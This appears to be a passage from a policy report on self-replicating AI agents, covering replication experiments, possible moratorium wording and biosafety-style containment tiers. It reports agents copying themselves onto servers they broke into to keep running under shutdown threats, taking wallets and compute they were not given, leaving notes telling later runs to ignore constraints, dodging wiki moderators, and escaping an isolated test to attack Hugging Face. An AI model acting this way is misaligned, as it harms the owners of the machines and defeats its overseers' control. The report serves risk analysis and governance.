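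| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Newer models did much better. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Almost none of that gain came from better hacking, because Claude Opus 4 already took control of the server in every attempt but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. The newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 13% of attempts, while its predecessor never succeeded on the same hardware. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed one more than four times its size.

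Refusals offered little protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of attempts on the first server, none on a second and 78% on a third. Air and colleagues could often get past a refusal by calling the task a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone who holds open weights can also train the refusals away. The last column is therefore the better guide to what a determined person could achieve. Refusals matter more for an ordinary user whose agent drifts towards copying itself.

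The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from cloud companies, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. The agent broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each machine had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

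The conditions of this demonstration favoured the agents. Each server had one easily exploited weakness, no further defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agents were given the address of their next target, which always had processors able to run the model. In the real world, an agent would have to find such machines itself. However, the researchers had not trained any model for the task or tuned the harness to it, and either step might have raised the success rates.

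### How many targets a copy would need

These success rates can be turned into a threshold for growth. Suppose that each copy reaches n machines like the test servers before someone shuts it down, and that it has a chance p of installing a working copy on each one. It will then make n × p copies on average, so

R = n × p,

and R is above 1 when n is greater than 1/p.

Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts, so a copy would need more than five such targets (1/p = 5.3) to average more than one success. That rate comes from only 47 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%, which would put the number of targets needed between four and ten.

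That calculation assumes that every new copy goes on to attack other machines. In most tests, a copy counted as a success once it answered requests, and the researchers' software launched the next attack. When the agent had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts, or 6%. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 targets. The model also succeeded in 6% of attempts against the third server in the sequence.

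Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 81% cannot be used in the same way, because the copies it installed were Qwen agents, which would then spread at Qwen's rate. A strong model that installs a weaker one raises the number of releases, but R in later generations depends on the weaker model.

Nobody knows the real values of n and p. A copy might have time for many attempts. If it went unnoticed for ten days, the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion, and made one attempt an hour, it could make 240 attempts. Its spread would then depend on how many of the machines it tried were as easy to break into as the test servers. If one in 100 were that easy and the rest were impossible, the copy would meet 2.4 easy targets on average, and R would be 0.46. If one in 40 were that easy, it would meet six, and R would be 1.14. A fairly small error in estimating how many machines are vulnerable could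 therefore change the forecast from an outbreak that dies out to one that grows.

Even these calculations are too simple, because R would fall as copies competed for the same machines and owners fixed weaknesses. Better models would raise R, and so would smaller models, which can run on more machines.

### Would agents copy themselves unprompted?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure how inclined agents are to copy themselves by giving them a reason to do so without telling them to. The agents ran as a service on a group of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and stops copies of a service as demand changes. The researchers tested 21 models, a total that counts some models twice because they were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each had ten attempts at each of two tasks.

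In one task, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its service back to a healthy state. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both added copies every time, but Claude never made more than the task needed, while Qwen always did. In the other task, the agents were under threat and had to keep the service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down copies of it. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of attempts at this task, and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

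The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the same laboratory in Shanghai, gives results for all 21 models on the second task. Eleven of them made too many copies at least some of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies in ten attempts. The figures match those of Zhang and colleagues, except that the rows for two versions of one Qwen model are swapped. The two publications therefore describe the same experiment, so neither independently confirms the other.

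This experiment probably does not show a desire to replicate. The agents had permission to manage the number of copies, and an engineer given the same task would probably have added some too. The agents' commands often suggest confusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, set up a new group of copies that the automated process would leave alone, then checked the old group, saw that it was still shrinking, and set up another new group. The proprietary models also stayed on their companies' servers, so the new copies did not contain their weights.

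Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the machines' resources. With that rule, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two of ten attempts, down from nine without it. When the researchers also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. That difference of one attempt could easily be chance, but they describe it as a worrying sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override its instructions. Their table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies under the rule while Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in every attempt, although they write that the Claude models obeyed completely.

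AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In one of their scenarios, an agent working on another task found signs that people planned to shut it down, and in some attempts it copied itself to another machine without being told to.

Air and colleagues cite two similar results from 2024. Alexander Meinke and others found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to get its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

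The disagreement is largely about the word "spontaneous". In all these experiments, researchers did not tell the agent to copy itself, but instead of giving it an ordinary task, they set up a situation where copying would help it keep running or protect its goals. The results suggest that current models do not constantly try to replicate, but that some will when they have a reason. It is not known how often real work provides such a reason. Companies are training agents for longer and more independent tasks, and an agent with a long task has more to gain from continuing to run.

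### What agents have done on real systems

Reports from 2026 describe agents that obtained money, machine time or access that nobody had given them.

An AI agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME when its behaviour set off security alarms. Mining cryptocurrency means using processors to earn digital money, so an agent that can do it could in principle pay for more machines. ROME tried to use computing power already within its reach, though, and was not reported to have copied itself.

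On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment its task required. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the money. OpenAI discovered this only in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the case is one of 19 the company had published by mid-October. None of the cases the article describes in detail involves an agent starting a copy of itself.

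**Leaving instructions for later runs.** While OpenAI was training a version of its Astra model, the model wrote notes to its future self 27 times, telling it to disregard its usual constraints and feel no duty to be subservient. An earlier model left notes about hiding mistakes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes both cases. The Astra model copied no weights and started no new agents, but such notes could carry unwanted behaviour from one run to the next.

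From 24 May 2026, OpenAI agents wrote messages to one another on a German wiki. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents posted backups when a moderator began deleting their pages in June. One agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and created a page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the agents also saved information in case individual agents were shut down. The agents preserved text that another agent could read and use, not a running copy of any agent.

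**Taking over other companies' machines.** The most serious incident began when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal software store, and then to reach the internet through it.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the public site for AI models, and ran commands on dozens of its servers. They also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into a user's account at another, unnamed service.

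OpenAI has published a timeline of 16 events, none of which involves an agent copying its weights or starting another agent. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on test questions that they could not solve. They still came closer to self-propagation than those in the earlier incidents, because they gained control of computing power that nobody had granted them. They also combined the work and machine time of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and shared their methods of reaching the internet with other agents.

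The incident weakens one of the reassuring points about Palisade's tests, which is that the agents attacked easy servers at addresses they knew. Two months later, OpenAI's agents chose their own targets and exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to be as capable soon.

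### Prompts that spread by themselves

*Personality Self-Replicators* is an essay on agents that spread only their instructions and files and rely on a company's model. It discusses Moltbunker, whose makers advertise a network where agents could run copies of themselves without central control. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working service of this kind could plausibly appear within a year.

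This form of spreading is much easier for an agent because it doesn't have to steal weights or find powerful processors. Researchers have shown the basic mechanism in the laboratory. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Stav Cohen and others, in which a malicious prompt passed from one AI application to the next through stored text that the applications retrieved. No model copied itself in that experiment, or in the 2026 experiments in which malicious text spread between agents' memories.

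### Are hardware and shutdown the hard parts?

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown while operating outside anyone's control. At the time, leading models still failed most of the relevant tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI tracked this ability in their safety rules.

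Sceptics accept that an agent may be able to copy a file and start a program, but they think it would struggle to obtain enough hardware and to keep running once people tried to stop it. Air and colleagues partly agree. They concede that a leading company's model would have to get its own weights out or recreate them, and that it might then need far more hardware than the small models in their tests.

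A leading model would cost far more to run than a small one. Suppose that its weights take up 5 terabytes. A server with eight H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of memory for the weights, so the model would need about eight such servers. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, this would cost roughly $4,000 to $6,000 a day. Each copy would have to earn or steal that much to keep running, and about twice as much to support a second copy. That many machines would also be easy to notice. A model that runs on one processor costs only $24 to $48 a day, which an agent could cover with a little fraud or freelance work.

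The sceptical case is therefore strong for the most capable models and weaker for small open ones. Capable models are getting smaller and suitable processors are becoming more common, so Air and colleagues expect more servers to be able to host a copy.

AISI's results support only half of the sceptics' argument. The models it tested in 2025 did best at obtaining money and compute, which sceptics consider hard, although the tasks were simplified. They were much worse at keeping their access to a machine, even when no determined defender was trying to remove them.

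The OpenAI incidents provide some evidence about how quickly defenders notice and stop such agents. An alarm on 27 June 2026 led staff to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but the staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI recognised what was happening only three weeks later, after another alarm on 19 July. It began stopping the test runs that day and linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. OpenAI could stop the runs quickly because the model ran on machines it controlled.

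According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded in 2026 that models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start "minimal rogue deployments" inside the companies that built them. These companies already have the models' weights and the hardware, so an agent working inside one would not have to steal weights or rent hardware.

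## What exactly would a moratorium on self-propagating agents forbid?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took over other companies' computing power, but nobody has reported that any of them started a copy of itself. Their actions would have violated a ban on agents taking computing power without permission, but not a ban on agents copying themselves. Researchers can follow a moratorium only if they know beforehand what it forbids. Biologists have tried defining forbidden work by experiment, by pathogen and by outcome, and each approach has an equivalent for AI.

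### Experiments, lists and outcomes

The 1974 letter named the experiments it asked scientists not to do. For AI, the equivalent might be a request that nobody give an agent its own weights, access to a second machine and an instruction to copy itself there. A researcher would know immediately whether a planned test broke this rule, and it would have stopped most of the tests at Fudan University and Palisade Research. But a rule like this can name only experiments that people have thought of. It would not have stopped the Shanghai experiment in which agents made too many copies while trying to keep a service running, because nobody had told them to copy themselves. It also would not have covered OpenAI's agents, whose testers were measuring hacking ability.

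Many older American rules applied to lists of pathogens, but the U.S. Government dropped that approach in its 2026 policy. A list of AI models would go out of date quickly, so the European Union's AI Act uses the amount of training computation instead. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of an EU code of practice had expected the strictest duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 training operations might soon cover hundreds of models. It could also miss models that can spread between machines. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word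 fragment. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that spread across four machines in Palisade's test, would reach the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, so it may well fall short.

The 2026 policy on gain-of-function research specifies outcomes, which someone has to predict. Most proposed limits on AI also concern what a system does or could do.

### Lines already proposed for AI

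In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The proposal covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The statement is not binding. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

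The scientists wrote that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly, but their line on copying covers any system that is able to copy itself. On this reading, several models that anyone could download had already crossed the line on copying by 2025. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of what AI systems must not do, which would allow a model that could copy itself but never did.

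The Global Call for AI Red Lines began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One of its example red lines is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But the organisers endorse no particular line, and the signatures don't commit any company or government. The organisers asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but there was none as of early December.

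The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to binding anyone. It lists "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among possible sources of systemic risk, and names self-replication as one way people might lose control of a model. A company that signs the code promises to assess these risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not, but it does not promise that its models will be unable to copy themselves.

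Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Alibaba, whose open-weight models copied themselves in Palisade's tests. The AI Act is law, so companies that do not sign must comply with it in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce these rules, including by recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

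American proposals from 2026 cover related behaviour but, as reported, do not name self-replication. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill, described in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves or change their own shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and a new agency approves. It would also require controls to stop models escaping from laboratories, which could cover some kinds of copying.

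Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would let the government respond to a danger but would not make copying illegal. None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

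### The gain-of-function test, rewritten for agents

The US definition of dangerous gain-of-function research is more detailed than any of these lines, so it makes a useful starting point. Translated directly, it would read:

> Nobody may work on an AI agent that tries to copy itself without approval, does so, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the work could seriously harm society.

Unapproved copying is what self-propagating agents do: they start copies, or obtain compute for them, without a person approving each one.

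Suppose a criminal pays a programmer to build an AI worm, an agent that breaks into machines and copies itself onto each one. The draft forbids this from the day the programmer starts work, even if the worm never runs, because the programmer intends to create a self-propagating agent. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, so the rule's main benefit would be to let the authorities act before the worm is released.

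The Global Call's example is weaker here because a criminal who releases a worm has given it "explicit human authorization" to copy itself. The Beijing scientists also required human assistance, which a worm that spreads by itself doesn't have. The draft requires approval for each copy, but the criminal might claim to have approved them all in advance. The main thing the worm lacks is permission from the people who own the machines it spreads to.

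The words "copy of itself" leave another gap. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen agent. That agent was not a copy of Claude, and because Qwen is the weaker model, it was probably not a system "of similar or greater abilities" either. To close this gap, a rule would have to cover any new agent that can continue the spread.

In its safety tests, Palisade tried to get agents to copy themselves and succeeded, including across a chain of four machines where nobody approved each copy. The draft therefore forbids these tests only if they could seriously harm society. A test on an isolated network probably could not, but people could disagree about a chain of rented machines in four countries.

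The biological policy is stricter, because it forbids the outcome even if containment improves. For AI, this would mean testing the steps of replication separately, as AISI did, and never letting an agent finish replicating. Testers would then have to estimate the chance of a complete copy from the success rate at each step, which is unreliable if the same weakness causes failures at several steps.

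**Training a general coding model.** A company that trains such a model is not trying to make it copy itself, so the draft applies only if there is a "substantial risk" that it will. Suppose the finished model carries out a million tasks a day, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of producing an unapproved copy. The risk from a single task is negligible, but there would be one unapproved copy every ten days on average, and about a 95% chance of at least one in a month. A biologist assesses one project at a time, but a released model may run millions of times, so the rule would have to state the period and the amount of use over which to judge the risk.

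Lawmakers could avoid this forecast by banning the ability to self-propagate. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching those of people across a broad range of tasks. Similar wording in a ban on self-copying would cover most good coding models, because users can add a harness and train away refusals. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

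The last case is an agent that runs a cloud service and starts copies of itself when demand rises, without a person approving each one. The draft would forbid this if not for its condition about serious harm. A sensible rule would let a person approve copies in advance, up to a fixed number. Something outside the agent should enforce that limit, because agents with permission to manage the number of copies can still make too many, as some did in the Shanghai experiment.

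A version that deals with these problems might read:

> Nobody may build or run an agent that is meant to start other agents that can also spread, or that is likely to do so within a year of expected use, unless three conditions are met. A named person must have approved a maximum number of agents, the owners of all the machines involved must have agreed, and a control outside the agents must enforce the maximum.

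| Case | Direct translation of the DGOF test | The Global Call's example | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned AI worm | Forbidden | Arguably allowed, because its maker authorised it | Forbidden |
| Safety test of replication | Depends on the possible harm | Arguably allowed, because the testers authorised it | Allowed with the owners' consent and an enforced maximum |
| Training a general coding model | Depends on how people count the risk | Arguably forbidden if the model could copy itself without permission | Allowed, because a model without a harness is not yet an agent |
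| Cloud service that adds copies | Depends on the possible harm | Allowed if the operator authorised it | Allowed up to the maximum |

The revised rule still requires a forecast, but only about agents that someone builds or runs. It also does not stop the spread of the ability to self-copy. Anyone willing to break the rule could start with a public model and an ordinary harness.

### Why agents have no mirror ribosome

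Speakers at a 2026 meeting in Geneva identified the mirror ribosome as a crucial missing step towards mirror life, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Geneva emerging-science foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks. The mirror ribosome suits a narrow red line because scientists would recognise a mirror ribosome, nobody has made one yet, and few people need one for anything other than mirror life.

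An agent needs no comparable part to copy itself. It has to move files, install software and start a server, which system administrators do every day. If it breaks into machines, it uses skills that companies also want for finding security weaknesses in their own systems. Air and colleagues needed only general-purpose harnesses, and they point out that the visible signs of copying, such as large file transfers, are also routine at companies that run AI models. Removing these skills from a model would also remove much of what customers pay for.

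The timing is also worse for a moratorium on self-propagating agents, because software companies already depend on coding models, while no company depends on mirror cells. Adam Day of the United Nations University told the Geneva meeting that regulators often give a technology serious attention only after markets have come to depend on it.

A narrow rule could still cover the few activities that have little use except to help agents spread. Examples are training a model specifically to replicate, writing a harness for that purpose, and hosting agents where nobody can shut them down, as Moltbunker's makers advertise. Such a rule might help even though general tools are sometimes enough for agents to spread. Suppose each copy reaches four vulnerable machines and succeeds on 19% of them, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests. The reproduction number (R) is then 4 × 0.19 = 0.76, and the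 copying dies out. If special training doubled the success rate, R would be 1.52 and the population could grow.

This protection would probably be temporary, because ordinary progress could soon bring the gain the rule had prevented. Newer Claude models did far better than older ones in the same tests, with no sign that Anthropic was training them to spread.

### Should researchers build the hazard to measure it?

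Air and colleagues made self-copying agents to find out whether such agents were possible, much as influenza researchers in 2011 made a virus that spread between ferrets. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and published their prompts, set-up scripts and other experimental software for anyone to use.

One argument for such tests is that companies have become less committed to acting on this danger. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version left it out of the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Without outside tests, the public might not learn how quickly the ability is improving.

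A ban on testing would also undermine the proposed restrictions. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to show convincingly, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations", that their systems would not cross the red lines. Companies that sign the EU code must test their models with at least as much skill as likely misusers have. A developer that never let a model try to copy itself would have trouble meeting either standard.

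Testers can also argue that they create less danger than the ferret researchers did. The ferret experiments produced new viruses, while Palisade mainly demonstrated what models that were already public could do.

The strongest evidence for restricting tests is the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. A replication test that failed in the same way could release an agent that keeps spreading after the testers notice.

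Publishing the code for a replication test carries a separate risk, because anyone can later run it with a more capable model. The danger can therefore grow without further work by the researchers, whereas the recipe for a ferret virus still produces the same virus ten years later. Many of Palisade's attempts failed after the break-in, and a published harness that fixed those failures would help attackers as well as testers.

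Under the US policy on gain-of-function research, scientists' plans for reducing risk can include warning a journal before they submit a paper. The policy also encourages editors to review such papers more strictly. These measures would be less effective in AI, where researchers often post their papers and code online themselves.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other researchers need enough detail to check a surprising result. Without that detail, Pan and colleagues could only guess why their results differed from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

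The people who need the working code do not all have to get it from a public website. Under the EU's code of practice, companies can release test code securely to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, to show that others can reproduce their results. No workable channel of this kind existed for the ferret papers. AI researchers could publish their success rates and test conditions, and share the working code only with regulators and other qualified testers. Palisade's code may do little harm, because its targets were easy. But Palisade cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, so if a later model made the code dangerous, it would be too late to restrict it.

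## Can laboratory containment tiers be adapted to AI agents?

A moratorium that still allows safety tests on self-copying agents has to specify where researchers may run those tests. Biologists decide where microbes may be handled using biosafety levels (BSLs), four tiers of laboratory precautions that get stricter as the danger rises. Anthropic adapted the idea for AI in 2023. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems around isolation in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

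### Choosing a tier for a microbe

American laboratories choose a containment tier using *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH. They consider how easily the microbe infects people, by what route, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment is available. The tier also depends on the planned work. A laboratory can test blood samples for HIV at BSL-2, but it needs BSL-3 to grow the virus in industrial quantities.

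| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food, work on open benches |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Trained staff, restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, SARS virus | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and never recirculates |
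| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, a shower on leaving, an isolated zone with filtered exhaust |

The ability to spread does not by itself put a microbe in a high containment tier. The viruses that cause most colds spread very easily between people, but laboratories handle them at BSL-2 because colds are mild.

### Bacteria that cannot live outside

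Biosafety levels rely mostly on physical containment. Biological containment changes the organism so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. Under the NIH guidelines of 1976, researchers could do some experiments only in strains of *E. coli* so weak that fewer than one in 100 million cells would preserve the recombinant DNA outside the laboratory. The first strain NIH certified, made by Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama, was killed by bile and could not build its cell wall without a substance that human tissues do not make.

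A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so the benchmark of one survivor in 100 million allows some 10,000 survivors per litre. Whether they matter depends on whether their reproduction number (R) outside the laboratory is above 1. The benchmark measures survival over a short test, so it does not show whether R is above 1.

Curtiss's strain also had the weakness that it might find the missing substance in the remains of other bacteria. In 2015, teams at Harvard and Yale published a remedy in *Nature*. They altered the genetic code of *E. coli* so that several essential proteins worked only if they contained an artificial amino acid, which the bacteria could get only from the researchers. The Yale team kept about 100 billion cells of its best strain without the amino acid, for 7 days on plates and 20 days in liquid, and found no survivors. The Harvard team also found none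 among its best strains, in a test that could have detected about two survivors per trillion cells.

If a test of 100 billion cells finds no survivors, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a litre could contain 30 escapees, compared with the 10,000 that the old benchmark allowed, and a 100,000-litre industrial tank could contain three million.

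The new strains do so well because a cell has to overcome several dependences at once. Suppose there are three, and one cell in a million has a mutation that frees it from each one. If the mutations are independent, only one cell in a billion billion is free of all three.

### How often microbes get out

Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin collected reports of 4,079 infections caught in laboratories between 1930 and 1978, of which 168 were fatal. Fewer than a fifth of the infections followed a known accident. Lynn Harding and Karen Byers's survey of the next 20 years found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. The biosafety levels date from the early 1980s and may explain some of the improvement. But the surveys include only infections that were noticed and reported, and nobody recorded how many people were doing such work, so the surveys can't be used to calculate an infection rate.

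A 2024 review by Stuart Blacksell and others in *The Lancet Microbe* lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories between 2000 and 2021.

In 2004 two researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. Investigators suspected a batch of virus that colleagues had taken out of a high-containment laboratory without fully inactivating it. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one of the researchers died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains at a site licensed to handle the most dangerous animal viruses.

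The barriers around the Beijing laboratory seem to have worked. The mistake was treating the virus as safe enough for a lower containment tier. An AI company also has to decide whether a model is safe enough each time it moves one out of isolation.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. The rules used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 revision, describes these levels as "inspired by Biosafety Levels". ASL-1 is for models with very basic abilities, such as chess programs, and the safeguards become stricter as models become more capable.

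Biologists sort microbes into risk groups and then use a separate scale, biosafety levels, to decide what containment the work needs. Anthropic at first used "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for both the model and its safeguards. Since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the term has meant only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds have determined when a model needs more of them.

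ASL-3 is meant to make it hard for people to misuse a model or steal its weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to replace employees' permanent access to weights with temporary access that a colleague had to approve. It also planned to use fake weights to detect intruders. When it put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, it added limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

Such a speed limit works a little like a biosafety cabinet, because it uses a physical property of the hazard. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, 5 terabytes of weights would take almost six days to get out, which gives staff time to notice. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, at 119 gigabytes, would take a little over three hours. The limit is therefore a much weaker barrier for the small models that can spread most easily.

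Assigning a tier is harder for a model than for a microbe. Tuberculosis is as dangerous this year as it was last year, but a model can gain abilities when someone writes a better harness for it. Companies also have to test for those abilities, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

By 2026 Anthropic had partly given up on tiers. It still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe its current protections, but it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable future models. It now wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, using whatever safeguards fit. OpenAI is moving the same way. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a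 frontier model. It concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

This change makes sense because a software barrier that contains one model may fail against the next, whereas an air filter that stops one bacterium will stop others of the same size, so a list of laboratory equipment can serve for decades. But an inspector can check whether a laboratory has the right doors far more easily than whether a company's argument is sound. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, welcomes Anthropic's new public risk reports but says they still largely rely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

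### How replication lost its tier

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, the ability to replicate and adapt without help triggered ASL-3. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint at which it would test a model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out what the threats were. It had since decided that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

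Replication has not been among the thresholds since version 3.0, of February 2026. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- being able to commit serious sabotage in a position of trust, for instance inside an AI company;
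- automating the work of top research teams.

The sabotage threshold might apply to an agent that copied itself inside Anthropic. It would not obviously apply to one spreading between strangers' servers.

OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories, in which a model rated "High" or "Critical" needs specific safeguards, and research categories, which the company only studies. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed autonomous replication among the research categories, which could cause severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria" for tracking. The *Preparedness Framework* repeats this definition. OpenAI adopted a second set of rules in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the older framework remains in use.

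The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change. He thought the danger was clearly not too immature to track, because AISI had published RepliBench, its tests of the steps in replication, the same week. Later results support him. In May 2026 a public model copied itself across four machines, which no model had been shown to do when OpenAI made its decision.

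The companies have a defence similar to the reason for handling cold viruses at BSL-2. Copying is harmful mainly because of what the copies do, and both companies have rules for some of the worst things they could do. OpenAI also tracks hacking ability, which an agent needs to spread by breaking into machines. In August 2026 the company warned that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, so a capable self-copying agent might get strict safeguards because of its hacking ability.

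But anyone who controls a spreading agent can give it new instructions, which nobody can do with a cold virus. An agent that had only copied itself could start stealing passwords the next day on every machine it had reached. Hacking tests would also miss an agent that rents its machines, and they reveal little about whether an agent can install a working copy, the step at which Claude Opus 4 usually failed in Palisade's tests. Restoring replication at least as a checkpoint would require little of the companies.

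### OpenAI's sealed training systems

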